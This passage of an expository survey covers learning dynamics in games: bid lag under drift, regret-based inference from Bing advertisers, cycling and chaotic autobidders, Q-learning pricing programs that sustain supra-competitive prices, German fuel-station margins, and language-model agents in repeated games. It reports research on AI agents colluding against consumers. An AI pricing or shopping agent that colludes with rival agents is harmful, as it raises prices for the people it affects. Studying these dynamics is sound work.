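| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 0.016 | 0.063 | 0.089 | 0.11 |
| 0.005 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 0.001 | 1.0 | 0.022 | 1.0 |

No constant rate keeps play closer than 0.11 to the equilibrium here, and halving that distance requires drift eight times slower. The vanishing rate 1/n does worst in the long run. Apart from noise, it makes play the average of all past equilibria, so after 10,000 rounds the agent is 5 units behind. With several agents and linear gradients, the lag is at most d/(γλ), because λ is the weakest pull.

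The best rate also depends on how the equilibrium moves. If it takes steps of 0.001 in random directions instead of always moving the same way, most of the movement cancels out. The best rate is then d/σ = 0.001, and the agent's typical distance from the equilibrium is 0.03. But an agent that uses this rate when the drift is steady ends up one unit behind the equilibrium.

Lag also differs from noise because it is predictable. Suppose the value of the resource in the two-buyer Kelly auction rises from 4.5 at midnight to 6.4 at noon, and the equilibrium bid rises steadily from 1 to 1.5. If the buyers update once a minute at γ = 0.01, their bids trail the equilibrium by about 0.1 for most of the morning. In the afternoon, when the value falls again, they bid about 0.1 above it. A forecaster who assumes equilibrium bids will overestimate revenue every morning, but won't notice the error in whole-day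 averages.

### A sudden change of rival

When a competitor replaces its bidding system, the equilibrium may jump. After a jump of size J, the gap shrinks roughly like e^(−γλn), so average play comes within a distance R of the new equilibrium after about

ln(J/R)/(γλ)

rounds. At γ = 0.016 and λ = 1, it takes about 140 rounds to recover from a jump of 1 to within 0.11, which is the typical distance under steady drift. If some rival changes its system every 100 rounds, a fifth of each jump still remains when the next one comes.

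Faster learning shortens the recovery but adds noise. Suppose the equilibrium jumps a distance J in a random direction every M rounds, where M is much longer than the recovery time. These jumps add about J²/(2γλM) to the mean squared distance, and the best learning rate is γ = J/(σ√M). For a jump of 1 every 1,000 rounds, that gives γ = 0.032 and a typical distance of 0.18.

The invariant distributions in the earlier cases belong to fixed games, and play never reaches them if the game changes too often. If rivals replace their bidding systems in a stable random pattern, play may still have a long-run distribution, but it depends on how often they switch and which systems they adopt. An equilibrium analysis of the current market includes neither factor. A new system may also change the game so much that strong monotonicity fails.

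These recovery times assume gradient steps from the current action. An agent that picks from a finite list by exponential weights can take far longer, because it must first eliminate the gap it has accumulated between the actions' scores. In the coordination game, agents at (B, B) had gaps near −100 after 1,000 rounds. If a new rival then made A better by 1 per round, an agent with γ = 0.1 would need another 1,000 rounds to become indifferent between the two actions. Recovery time grows with the length of the old game. The tracking theorem of Duvocelle and colleagues excludes the entropic regularizer for the related reason that the distance this regularizer uses has no upper limit. They mention restarting the learning at intervals as one remedy.

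### What advertisers' bids show

Economists usually infer what a click is worth to an advertiser by assuming that the market is in equilibrium, so that each bid is a best response. *Econometrics for Learning Agents* (Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2015) assumes only that advertisers have low regret. Suppose an advertiser got 100 clicks for $80 in a week. A higher fixed bid would have brought 120 clicks for $110, and a lower one 80 clicks for $56. If a click were worth more than $1.50, the advertiser would regret not bidding more, and if it were worth less than $1.20, it would regret not bidding less. An advertiser without regret must therefore value a click between $1.20 and $1.50. If the analyst allows up to $2 of regret, the range widens to $1.10 to $1.60.

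Nekipelov and colleagues applied this method to nine advertising accounts on Microsoft's search engine Bing over one week. All were in the same industry and changed their bids often, some several times an hour, which suggests that software set the bids. For each listing (an advertisement paired with a search term), the researchers chose the value that minimized relative regret. About 30 percent of the listings in a typical account then had almost no regret. For the rest, regret was spread fairly evenly between zero and 40 percent of what the best fixed bid would have earned. Bids averaged about 60 percent of the inferred value.

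The researchers interpret the high-regret listings as still learning. If this is right, most listings were not at equilibrium that week. But nobody observed the advertisers' true values, and the method assumes that these stayed constant all week. A listing whose value changed midweek would appear to have high regret. The method could also underestimate regret, because the analyst picks the value that minimizes it.

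Noti and Syrgkanis (2020), in *Bid Prediction in Repeated Auctions with Learning*, tested whether such models can predict bids. Their data covered several thousand bidders on 13 popular Bing keywords over two weeks. For each auction, they knew the expected clicks and cost of alternative bids from 0.1 to 5 times the bidder's actual bid. They estimated each bidder's value from its regret, fitted a learning rate to the first 90 percent of its record, and predicted its bids hour by hour for the rest, which averaged about 20 hours.

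A second test used 762 days on which a bidder bid significantly more in the daytime than at night. The models learned from the nights and had to predict the following 12 hours of daytime bids. The table shows the average error as a percentage of the actual bid, with outliers removed:

| Prediction method | Stable market | Shift from night to day |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient steps | 12.0% | 16.5% |
| Best response to the previous hour | 27.4% | 19.7% |
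| Best response to all past hours | 23.8% | 16.8% |
| Linear model of the last two bids | 10.7% | 22.1% |
| Random forest (a machine-learning method) using the last two bids | 10.4% | 20.3% |

The two columns cover periods of different lengths, so errors can only be compared within a column. In the stable market, bidders did not jump to the best response each hour, and a model that moves bids only part of the way there had less than half the error of one that moves them all the way. Much of this advantage may come from predicting that bids change little, since the methods that used only past bids did slightly better still. After the shift, these methods kept predicting low night-time bids, and the models based on incentives became more accurate than they were. Even the crude best-response model then did about as well as the random forest.

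The usual equilibrium estimates assume that bidders best-respond, but this tests only part of an equilibrium forecast, because the models received each hour's competition as data after the hour ended. An analyst who forecasts a whole market must also predict what rivals will do, and errors about one bidder then affect the predictions about the others.

Noti and Syrgkanis reduced the error in the stable market from 12.0 to 10.8 percent by assuming that bidders also aim for a certain level of visibility, regardless of how many clicks it brings. If bidders do have this goal, an equilibrium computed only from clicks and costs belongs to a slightly different game from the one they are playing.

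Other researchers have extended the approach. *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (2016) tests the low-regret method on 120 bidders in a laboratory, leaving out the first half of play as a learning phase. Hartline reports that a version by Nisan and Noti, which treats values with lower regret as more likely, predicted better than classical models on several experimental datasets. *Advancing Ad Auction Realism* (2023) models bidders as learning algorithms and infers the distribution of their values from bids on a large shopping website.

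### Bidding software that never settles

Bids can also keep moving when the market is fixed and all feedback is exact. Paes Leme and colleagues study return targets in second-price auctions, where each multiplier mᵢ changes continuously at the rate

dmᵢ/dt = Uᵢ(m),

and Uᵢ is the value that bidder i wins minus what it pays. With two bidders and values that vary smoothly across impressions, they prove that the multipliers converge to an equilibrium unless they grow without limit. There may be several equilibria, some of them unstable.

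With three bidders, the multipliers can cycle. Suppose bidder 1 usually sets the price that bidder 2 pays, bidder 2 the price that bidder 3 pays, and bidder 3 the price that bidder 1 pays. If bidder 1's multiplier rises, bidder 2 pays more, so its software lowers its multiplier. Bidder 3 then pays less and its multiplier rises, which makes bidder 1 pay more. Bidder 1's multiplier then falls, and the same sequence follows with the rises and falls swapped. In simulations from three random starting points, the multipliers reached the same cycle each time.

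A ring of four bidders instead settled into one of two states in which high and low multipliers alternate. Nine bidders in three linked rings produced a pattern that never exactly repeats, because it combines cycles whose periods have no common multiple.

The advertisers may not notice any of this in their monthly reports. Each multiplier changes at the rate Uᵢ, so if it stays bounded, Uᵢ averages to zero over time, just as the traffic on each road averaged to its equilibrium share. Each advertiser then meets its return target in the long run, even if its bids never settle.

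Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions*, constructed markets in which the same software approximates Chua's circuit, an electronic circuit known for chaotic behavior. In their simulation, a small difference between two starting points doubled about every five units of time. Forecasts of individual bids would soon be useless, even if the analyst knew every value and rule. The chaos occurs in continuous time, so it isn't caused by taking steps that are too large.

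When the software updates in rounds, a much simpler market is enough, provided that the learning rate is high. Two bidders each value their favorite item at 2 and the other item at 1. If they start with the same multiplier m, each round changes it to

m e^(η(2−m)),

where η is the learning rate. Below η = 1 the equilibrium m = 2 is stable. At η = 1.10 there is a cycle in which m alternates between 1 and 3. From η = 1.61 the researchers prove Li-Yorke chaos, the kind that appeared in the traffic game. By the same argument as before, m still averages 2, so the average revenue matches the equilibrium value of 4. In another example, with a single bidder and minimum prices, chaos reduced both average revenue and average welfare to well below their equilibrium values.

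These results show only what is possible. Paes Leme and colleagues assume that the software knows all values, the supply of impressions and the competition perfectly, and that none of these change. Neither paper examines whether real bids cycle, and noise and drift in a live market could break up a delicate pattern or hide it. The chaos in the two-bidder example also gives way to a two-round cycle if the software never lets a multiplier fall below 1. This rule is sensible because lower multipliers only give up profitable impressions.

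Some predictions hold whether or not the bids converge to an equilibrium. For example, Anagnostides and colleagues cite proofs that certain gradient-based bidding rules achieve at least half the best possible "liquid welfare", which counts an advertiser's value only up to what it can pay.

### Predicting the direction of a change

An economist might accept all of this and still use equilibrium analysis. A platform considering a new rule often wants to know whether revenue will go up or down. A model can get this right even if its predicted bids are too high or too low, because errors that are similar before and after the change partly cancel when the two predictions are compared.

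For example, suppose the two buyers in the Kelly auction overestimate their gradients by 0.1. When the resource is worth 4.5, their bids settle around 1.13 instead of the equilibrium bid of 1. When it is worth 6.4, they settle around 1.68 instead of 1.5. The equilibrium forecast is too low by 0.13 and 0.18 for the bids themselves, but by only 0.05 for the change between them, and it gets the direction of the change right. Noise of a similar size before and after the change has little effect on this comparison if the analyst averages over enough rounds, and lag affects it only until the bids catch up with the new value.

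I know of no field experiment in the sources on automated bidding that compares an equilibrium forecast with the result of a new auction format.

The closest evidence is a simulation based on real data in *Auctions Meet Bandits* (2025). It examines a platform that must score new advertisements before it knows how often people will click on them. A more optimistic initial score makes the new advertisements more competitive, which raises the prices that established advertisers pay. If the established advertisers' bids are held fixed, revenue rises with the initial score. When those advertisers adjust their bids, revenue still rises across the whole range of scores, but at the most optimistic score it is about 9 percent lower than the fixed-bid calculation predicts. That calculation ignores how bidders respond, so it is even simpler than an equilibrium forecast.

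The results on Bing support the same conclusion. Past bids were the better predictor while the market stayed the same, but a model of incentives was more useful after the market shifted. A new rule is also a shift, and there are no past bids made under it.

The defence is strongest where the equilibrium is unique and play stays near it both before and after the change. A new rule can also affect whether play settles. In one simulated market, Paes Leme and colleagues let the winner pay a weighted average of its own bid and the second-highest bid. The multipliers kept fluctuating when the weight on the second-highest bid was above about 0.85, and converged when it was lower. They also prove that under pure first-price rules all multipliers converge to 1 in every market, if the software keeps using a single multiplier (which may not be the best way to bid in such auctions). A platform that moves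 from second-price to first-price auctions may therefore end a cycle that its equilibrium model leaves out, and the change in revenue will then include the effect of ending it.

In second-price markets with budgets, equilibrium analysis may not show whether a new rule will raise or lower revenue. Afiouni and Kroer note that such a market can have several equilibria, which can violate natural monotonicity properties. Finding even an approximate equilibrium is, in general, as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in an arbitrary game. If a new rule moves the market from one equilibrium to another, revenue can fall even though the rule would have raised it had the market stayed at either one. To predict the direction of the change in such a market, an analyst needs to know the current multipliers and how the software adjusts them.

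## Pricing algorithms with memory: equilibrium of which game?

In the Cournot market with noisy feedback, each firm reacted only to its own accumulated gradients, and play stayed near the equilibrium of 3 units each. Now suppose the same two firms can remember each other's past output and react to it. If each makes 2.25 units, half of what a monopolist would make, the price is 5.5 and each earns 10.125 per round instead of 9. This is not an equilibrium of a single round, because a firm can earn 11.39 by making 3.375 units while the other makes 2.25. But if each firm plans to make 2.25 units as long as the other does, and 3 units forever after the other has made more, a firm that switches to 3.375 units gains 1.27 once and loses 1.125 in every later round.

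Whether cheating pays depends on the discount factor δ, the value to a firm today of one unit of profit in the next round. It does not pay if

1.27 ≤ 1.125 · δ/(1 − δ),

which holds when δ is at least 0.53.

A strategy in this repeated game is a plan for reacting to past play rather than a single quantity, and many pairs of plans are equilibria. It is still an equilibrium for both firms to make 3 units whatever has happened. If the firms are patient enough, the threat of returning to 3 units can also keep both firms at any equal output between 1.5 and 3 units each, and so sustain any price between 4 and 7. Under the general result, known as the folk theorem, sufficiently patient agents can sustain almost any feasible payoffs in equilibrium, as long as each agent gets more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence,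 Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, point to versions of the theorem for agents that remember only a few rounds.

The single round is as strongly monotone in the firms' quantities as before. But a strongly monotone game has at most one equilibrium and the repeated game has many, so the concentration theorem doesn't cover firms that learn plans.

### What Q-learning agents learned

Calvano and colleagues tested what simple learning programs do in such a game. Two firms sell similar but not identical products and compete on price. Each has a unit cost of 1 and chooses among 15 prices. The equilibrium price in a single round is about 1.47, and a monopolist selling both products would charge about 1.92.

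Each firm uses Q-learning. It remembers both prices from the previous round, which gives 15 × 15 = 225 possible states, and keeps a table with an estimated value for each price in each state. After charging price p in state s, earning profit π and arriving in state s′, it changes one of the table's 3,375 entries:

Q(s, p) ← (1 − α)Q(s, p) + α[π + δ · (the highest value in state s′)].

In the main experiment, α is 0.15 and δ is 0.95. In round t, the firm picks a random price with probability e^(−βt), where β is 4 × 10⁻⁶. Otherwise it charges the price with the highest value in its current state. The programs have no built-in model of demand or definition of punishment.

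Calvano and colleagues measured the profit gain, which is 0 percent at the single-round equilibrium and 100 percent at monopoly profits. They ran 1,000 sessions for each setting and stopped a session once neither firm's plan had changed for 100,000 rounds. Average gains ranged from 70 to 90 percent across 10,000 combinations of α and β. In the main experiment, the average was 85 percent with two firms, 64 percent with three and 56 percent with four.

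To find out why neither firm undercut the other, Calvano and colleagues forced one firm to cut its price for a single round after learning had ended. The other firm cut its own price in the next round, from 1.78 to about 1.54 in one example, and in most cases both returned to their old prices within five to seven rounds. The forced cut lowered the discounted profits of the firm that deviated by 3 to 4 percent on average and was unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases. The programs also priced much more competitively when the conditions for punishment were removed. The profit gain fell to 16 percent at a discount factor of δ = 0.35, and it was small for firms without memory.

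### Exploration that fades and exploration that stays

These experiments do not test persistent noise. The learning rate α is constant, but random pricing falls from 67 percent of rounds after 100,000 rounds to 1.8 percent after a million and 0.03 percent after two million. Demand is deterministic, so no randomness remains once exploration has faded. One variant came closer by adding random demand shocks that did not fade. The profit gain then fell from 85 to 80 percent, or to 70 percent with larger shocks.

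Continued exploration is harder on collusion because a firm cannot tell a rival's experiment from a deliberate price cut. Suppose every random price sets off six rounds of lower prices. If both firms keep their plans and each explores in 1 percent of rounds, they spend about 11 percent of the time in price wars. If each explores in 5 percent of rounds, that share rises to 46 percent, so high prices are worth less to them.

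Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, study exploration that never fades, which they argue deployed programs need to keep up with changing markets. Their agents remember one round and play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each agent earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Cooperative strategies can still dominate on average over time, and a boundary computed from the expected learning dynamics predicts well, in simulations, when defection will not dominate. By contrast, *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites work in which Q-learning sellers with enough random exploration do not collude at all. Whether persistent exploration restores the single-round equilibrium therefore depends partly on how much the agents explore.

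### Training time and design

Learning took about 850,000 rounds on average at a typical setting, or 97 years if firms change prices once an hour. Calvano and colleagues reply that profits start to rise much earlier and that firms can train their programs offline. But when they paired trained programs with new partners, the profit gain dropped from 85 percent to about 20 percent. It then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original training time, which is still years at one price change per hour. The survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) cites a study in which collusion broke down when programs moved from their training environment to the market.

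*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) used a faster program, soft actor-critic. Its neural networks learn about nearby prices from each observation, and it always keeps some randomness while it learns. The program reached prices above the competitive level within 50,000 rounds, or about six years of hourly prices. A one-round price cut was unprofitable in 36 percent of the cases tested.

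That is weaker support for learned collusion than it may seem. After 10,000 rounds, when prices were still close to competitive, the share of unprofitable cuts was already 41 percent. The average profit gain at the end was about 30 percent, below Frick's 40 percent benchmark for uniform pricing. The gain exceeded 50 percent in about one session in ten. Frick has shown that fast collusion is possible, but it is far from the usual outcome of these runs.

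Results also depend on details of the program that no description of the market would include:

- **What the program updates.** Q-learning revises only the value of the price it charged. If it also works out what the other prices would have earned, it stops colluding, according to simulations and a proof for agents without memory that *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) cites.
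- **How many prices it can choose from.** Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the original experiment with a fixed two million rounds of training. The average price went from 64 percent of the way to the monopoly price with 15 possible prices to 23 percent with 200. Calvano and colleagues, who trained until plans stopped changing, still found a profit gain of 70 percent with 100 prices.
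- **Whether the market changes.** When a competitor entered and left at random, staying for 1,000 or 10,000 rounds on average, the profit gain in the original study fell below 60 percent. Both firms were at a best reply in fewer than a tenth of those sessions.

It is also unclear how many firms use programs like these. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* finds no evidence that Q-learning is widespread in pricing. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm* (2025) reports a survey in which 27 percent of repricing software vendors described their algorithms as self-learning, without specifying the method.

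### Collusion or failed learning?

High prices can also come from programs that have not learned that undercutting is profitable. In 2008, Waltman and Kaymak found that Q-learning firms in a repeated Cournot game produced less than the equilibrium quantity. Calvano and colleagues point out that the reduction was even larger for short-sighted firms without memory, which cannot punish rivals. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) describes how researchers have since distinguished "genuine" collusion, in which punishment sustains high prices, from "spurious" collusion, in which firms have missed a profitable price cut.

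Calvano and colleagues classify their own results as genuine collusion. In about half the sessions of the main experiment, both firms' plans were best replies along the path of play, and the average loss from not playing a best reply was only 0.2 percent. The plans were rarely best replies after every possible history, as a stricter kind of equilibrium requires.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 pairs in the same market and reached a different conclusion. They confirmed that a one-round price cut is unprofitable in 92 percent of pairs. Then they froze each firm's plan and calculated the best reply to it. Switching to that reply would have raised a firm's discounted profit by 17.5 percent on average, and both firms were already playing best replies in only one pair.

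The two findings are compatible if we consider what a firm does after cutting its price. A firm that cuts its price once and then returns to its old plan takes part in the price war that follows. A firm with a better plan accounts for its partner's reaction and may keep deviating. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso read the original 0.2 percent as the loss from a single wrong price, with the old plan resuming afterwards. In an equilibrium of the repeated game, no change of plan is profitable, so their test is the relevant one here. Their shorter training may explain part of the 17.5 percent gain, but the average gain was still large, at 10.4 percent, in five pairs that they trained until plans stopped changing.

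They also question whether the price war is a punishment. When they forced one firm to raise its price to the monopoly level, its partner cut its own price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs. In 914 pairs, all 225 states led back to the same long-run prices, so prices would return after any disturbance. Calvano and colleagues had argued that a system merely returning to its long-run prices would not react to a small cut with a deeper one, as theirs did. But in their own map of one pair's plans, almost every state leads first to low prices and then up to the long-run ones, so small and large disturbances both lead to deep cuts.

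This matters to a forecaster because it affects how long high prices last. If two programs are close to an equilibrium of the repeated game, a cleverer competitor can gain little by exploiting either of them, so their prices have some protection. If a competitor could gain 10 or 17 percent by exploiting one of them, prices stay high only until one finds out how. Within four rounds, three quarters of the programs undercut an opponent that was willing to keep prices high but would punish any cut forever.

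### Agents that explore less when they earn more

Nobody has a general theorem about where Q-learning with memory ends up. Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, prove one for a different kind of learner. Their firms play the repeated game in long blocks of rounds, called epochs, and each epoch has four steps:

1. **Play.** Each firm has a belief about how its rivals react to every recent history. It plays a smoothed best response to that belief, with a small bonus for randomizing, and does not change its plan during the epoch.
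2. **Test.** With some fixed probability, a firm checks its belief against noisy observations of its rivals' output. It rejects the belief if a different one would make the observations much more likely.
3. **Revise.** A firm that rejects its belief draws a new one at random. A firm whose belief passes still draws a new one with probability ξ^(f(V)), where ξ is a small number, V is the discounted profit that the firm expects and f is an increasing function. Since ξ is below 1, a firm that expects to earn more explores less.
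4. **Respond.** Each firm computes the smoothed best response to its current belief, and the next epoch begins.

When all beliefs are accurate enough to pass, every firm is nearly best-responding to what the others do, so play is an approximate equilibrium. This lasts until a firm explores. Its new plan can make the other firms' beliefs wrong, and they then redraw until everyone's beliefs fit again, perhaps at a different equilibrium. The firm that expects the lowest f(V) is the most likely to explore. As ξ tends to zero, play spends almost all epochs at the equilibria that last longest, which are those where the lowest f(V) among the firms is highest. Only these equilibria are stochastically stable, in the sense used for the coordination games.

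To apply this to Cournot competition, Wang and Wu need to show that a collusive equilibrium exists, and they build one using a punishment of fixed length. The firms produce cooperative quantities unless one of the last few signals looked like cheating, and otherwise produce the single-round equilibrium quantities. In the market at the start of this section, cheating gains a firm 1.27 and each round of punishment costs it 1.125, so two rounds are enough to deter cheating if δ is at least 0.67. Noise sometimes triggers a punishment when nobody has cheated, so the firms must observe output accurately. They must also remember enough rounds to complete the punishment.

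This equilibrium gives every firm more than the single-round equilibrium does, so the selected outcome cannot leave the worst-off firm at the single-round level. Every stochastically stable outcome of the repeated Cournot game is therefore collusive, given enough patience, recall and accuracy, and suitable learning parameters. If the firms have equal costs, each earns more than its Cournot-Nash profit, and profits can come arbitrarily close to the monopoly level.

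The guarantee is weaker when costs are unequal. If the unit costs were 1 and 4, the Cournot-Nash profits would be 16 and 1, and the theorem would guarantee only that both firms earn more than 1. The low-cost firm could earn less than 16. Calvano and colleagues found a related pattern in their simulations with unequal costs, where the less efficient firm got a disproportionate share of the gain from collusion, though their programs used a different exploration rule.

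### How much rests on the exploration rule

In this theorem, equilibrium analysis identifies the candidates, and the function f determines which one is selected. Suppose the only candidates are a competitive equilibrium, in which each firm earns 9 per round, and a collusive one, in which each earns 10. Counting powers of ξ, with ξ = 0.01, gives the rough figures below. They omit constant factors such as the number of firms and the chance that a new belief leads to the other equilibrium.

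| f at profits of 9 and 10 | Chance of exploring at 9 and at 10 | Long-run odds of collusion | Epochs before firms leave the competitive equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 10 | 10⁻¹⁸ and 10⁻²⁰ | 100 to 1 | 10¹⁸ |
| 0.1 and 1.1 | 0.63 and 0.0063 | 100 to 1 | 1.6 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.01 and 0.01 | 1 to 1 | 100 |
| 1.1 and 0.1 | 0.0063 and 0.63 | 1 to 100 | 160 |

Wang and Wu's theorem covers only the first two rows, because it requires f to increase with profit. Both rows lead to collusion, but with the first function it would take longer than a human lifetime to appear. If firms explore equally often whatever they earn, the same counting makes every candidate stochastically stable, so collusion is no longer singled out. If they explore more when they earn more, perhaps because they can afford it, the competitive equilibrium is selected.

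The functions can also differ between firms. A firm that is harder to satisfy explores more at any given profit, so the outcomes that last are those where it earns a high profit. None of these changes affects demand, costs, patience or the set of equilibria.

It is reasonable to assume that f is increasing if managers leave a profitable program alone and adjust one that earns less than they hoped. The assumption does not fit the programs of Calvano and colleagues, which explored on a schedule that did not depend on profit.

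The theorem also does not cover persistent noise in the sense used so far. Individual observations stay noisy, but as ξ falls the epochs grow long enough for the firms to average the noise out, as a vanishing learning rate would. Exploration and testing errors both vanish in the limit.

The firms must also know how output affects their profit, start and stop their epochs together, and restart the game to collect data. With two firms, ten output levels and a memory of two rounds, a belief must cover 10,101 histories even if the signals contain no noise. There are at least 10^10,101 such beliefs, and firms that draw them at random will not find matching ones in any practical amount of time. Wang and Wu acknowledge that their method does not scale well. Their result shows which equilibria would last under this rule, but not how real sellers would find them.

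### Petrol stations in Germany

The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, did not know which stations had bought the software, so they looked for abrupt changes in how each station priced. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, describe the four markers: the number of price changes per day, the speed of reaction to competitors, the response to crude oil prices, and the response to local weather. The researchers counted a station as an adopter if at least two markers changed within four weeks. About 20 percent of stations met this test, most of them in the summer of 2017.

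Stations that adopt may differ from others in ways that also affect their margins. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, since headquarters may help to pay for the software. Using these predictions, they estimated that adoption raised margins by roughly 15 percent. Stations without a nearby competitor saw no increase. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted, and then by almost 40 percent compared with markets where none did. An earlier version of the study, a working paper by Assad and colleagues, estimated increases of 9 percent outside monopoly markets and 28 percent in two-station markets where both adopted.

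Better demand forecasting does not easily explain the pattern across markets, because it should help a monopolist too. The pattern is consistent with software that softens competition. Stations in fully adopting markets also became more likely to respond immediately to a competitor's price cut with a cut of their own, but no more likely to follow an increase. Speed of reaction was one of the markers used to identify adopters, so some change in response speed was expected, but this method did not guarantee a difference between cuts and increases.

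The data do not show how the software works. Stations may have bought the same product from one supplier, which could coordinate their prices without either program learning to punish price cuts. Or someone may have programmed the software to match price cuts. Frick notes that margins took a couple of years to rise, which would fit gradual learning, though human sellers have also taken about that long to coordinate. If brands changed other policies when they introduced the software, the estimates also include the effects of those changes.

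The study compares stations with and without pricing software, but nobody calculated the single-round equilibrium margin. Stations with human managers may already have had margins above it. The study does suggest that margins can change by tens of percent when the method of setting prices changes, even if the sellers, their costs and their customers stay much the same.

### Was the equilibrium wrong, or was it the wrong game?

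One can read these results as a failure of equilibrium analysis. An economist who forecast the single-round price of 1.47 for the Q-learning sellers would have been wrong in almost every session, and waiting longer or reducing the noise would not have helped. This criticism is fair if the economist knew that the programs remembered past prices and valued future profits.

The usual defence of equilibrium analysis is that the forecaster solved the wrong game, and that high prices are an equilibrium of the repeated game. This is a theorem for Wang and Wu's firms. It is at best partly true for Q-learning, because in many trained pairs a firm could still gain 10 percent or more by changing its strategy. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) offers another candidate for the right game, in which each firm commits to an algorithm and prices can be high without threats. An analyst who can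 choose the game after seeing the prices can call nearly any outcome an equilibrium.

The defence also makes the forecast much less informative. If we know that both programs in the two-firm Cournot market ignore history, we can predict a price close to 4. If we know only that they are patient and remember past output, any price from 4 to 7 is consistent with equilibrium. Knowing that they also follow Wang and Wu's rule, with an increasing f and enough time, narrows the forecast to a price near the monopoly level of 5.5. Knowing instead that they explore at a constant rate does not narrow the range without a simulation.

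## Language-model agents in repeated games

A Q-learning program changes one number in a table after each round, using a rule that an analyst can read. A large language model, which is trained on huge amounts of text to continue a given text, has no written rule for playing the game. It receives a description of the game (the prompt) and a record of earlier rounds, and its reply contains the next action. Developers have begun to propose such agents for pricing and shopping, and several writers predict how groups of them will behave from the game's equilibrium.

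### Where published arguments assume convergence

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, sort the failures of groups of AI agents by the agents' goals. Agents with the same goal may miscoordinate, agents with different goals may end up in conflict, and agents that ought to compete may collude. They also claim that aligning each agent with its own user does not prevent conflict if the users' interests diverge. This claim rests on incentives and doesn't require learning to converge, because one possible path to conflict is enough to show that a safeguard is insufficient. Predicting that such agents will usually be in conflict would also require knowing how much time their play spends in each outcome. Hammond and colleagues treat these dynamics separately, listing feedback loops, cycles and chaos under risk factors that are largely independent of the agents'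 precise incentives.

*LLM Active Alignment* (2026) calls Nash equilibrium "a natural choice for behavioral predictions" about populations of language models, because equilibria are stable under strategic pressure. For such predictions to hold, the agents must also reach an equilibrium and return to it after errors. The paper also notes that a language model's "action" is a policy for answering every possible prompt and history, so the space of strategies is enormous. That size is a reason to doubt that agents find an equilibrium by trial and error.

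*Who Is Really Playing?* (2026) concerns models that advise many people at once. In its example, three models advise planners, burglars and drivers, and each model has most of the clients in one group and a tenth of those in each of the other two. The paper proves an approximate version of the folk theorem for the repeated game. The unusual difficulty in the proof is that the models can detect a deviation but can't tell which of them deviated. The theorem doesn't require play to converge, and it doesn't predict how the models will play.

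*Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (Deshpande and Jacobson, 2026) suggests requiring the few largest firms in a market to play best responses, so that prices fall to the Nash level. This proposal depends on convergence. It worked in the paper's simulated markets, where best responses reach equilibrium within a few rounds, but best responses don't converge in all Cournot markets. With linear demand, if each of N firms produces δ more than its equilibrium quantity and then all best-respond at once, each ends up (N − 1)δ/2 below that quantity. The error halves every round with two firms, stays the same size with three, and grows with four or more.

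### A convergence theorem for agents that form beliefs

Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, tries to prove convergence for language-model agents. His agents do not follow payoff gradients. They form beliefs about each other's strategies, and the argument has four steps:

1. Each agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. If it never rules out anything that can actually happen, its forecasts of the others' play become accurate along the path that play takes.
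2. The agent draws one strategy at random from its beliefs and plays a best reply to it. Kang considers this a better model of a language model than exact maximization, because these models sample their replies.
3. The loss from using a single draw is at most the probability that two draws would differ, if payoffs run from 0 to 1. An agent that puts 90 percent on one strategy and 10 percent on another loses at most 0.18. At 99 percent, it loses at most 0.02.
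4. As the beliefs concentrate on strategies that call for the same reply, the loss disappears. From some round on, play is close to an approximate Nash equilibrium of the rest of the repeated game.

The theorem also covers agents that see only their own payoffs, with random errors. The errors do no lasting harm because each observation counts for less as evidence accumulates, as it would under a vanishing learning rate.

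Several conditions limit what one can forecast with the theorem. The opponent's true strategy must be on the finite list that the agent considers. Each agent must learn in the same way from the first round on, so if an agent's model is replaced mid-game, the argument has to start again. The theorem also excludes games in which every agent would do worse by committing to one action that the others can anticipate than by randomizing. In Matching Pennies, for example, an agent that commits to heads loses 1 every round, while one that randomizes evenly loses nothing on average. Finally, patient agents have many equilibria in a repeated game, and the theorem does not determine which one they will reach.

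Kang tested the idea with Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model, in five two-player games of at least 200 rounds, with 20 runs per setting. In his Prisoner's Dilemma, each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other loses 5. The first version of the agent chose an action directly. The second predicted the opponent's next move and then replied to it, a method from *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023). In that study, as in other earlier ones, cooperation appeared but depended on the opponent and on small changes in the prompt. In the third version, the model guessed the opponent's strategy from a list, and a simulation then found a good reply.

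In rounds 190 to 200, nearly all play matched some equilibrium, except that the simplest agent never did so in a game about selling goods of uncertain quality. This test is easy to pass, however, because in the Prisoner's Dilemma both mutual cooperation and mutual defection count, which are two of the four possible outcomes. Kang then named a particular cooperative pattern in the prompt and told the agents to expect it from their opponent. In rounds 190 to 200, the first two versions never followed it in any game, and the third followed it at least 99.5 percent of the time.

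When the agents had to learn their payoffs from noisy observations, the third version followed the pattern in 73 to 79 percent of the final rounds, depending on the game. These averages pool 20 runs of 11 rounds each, so a figure of 75 percent could arise if 15 runs settled on the pattern and five settled elsewhere, or if every run left the pattern about a quarter of the time. The two cases would call for different forecasts, because the first would resemble a coordination game with several stable outcomes and the second would resemble fluctuation around a single equilibrium.

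### How these agents differ from the learners in the theorems

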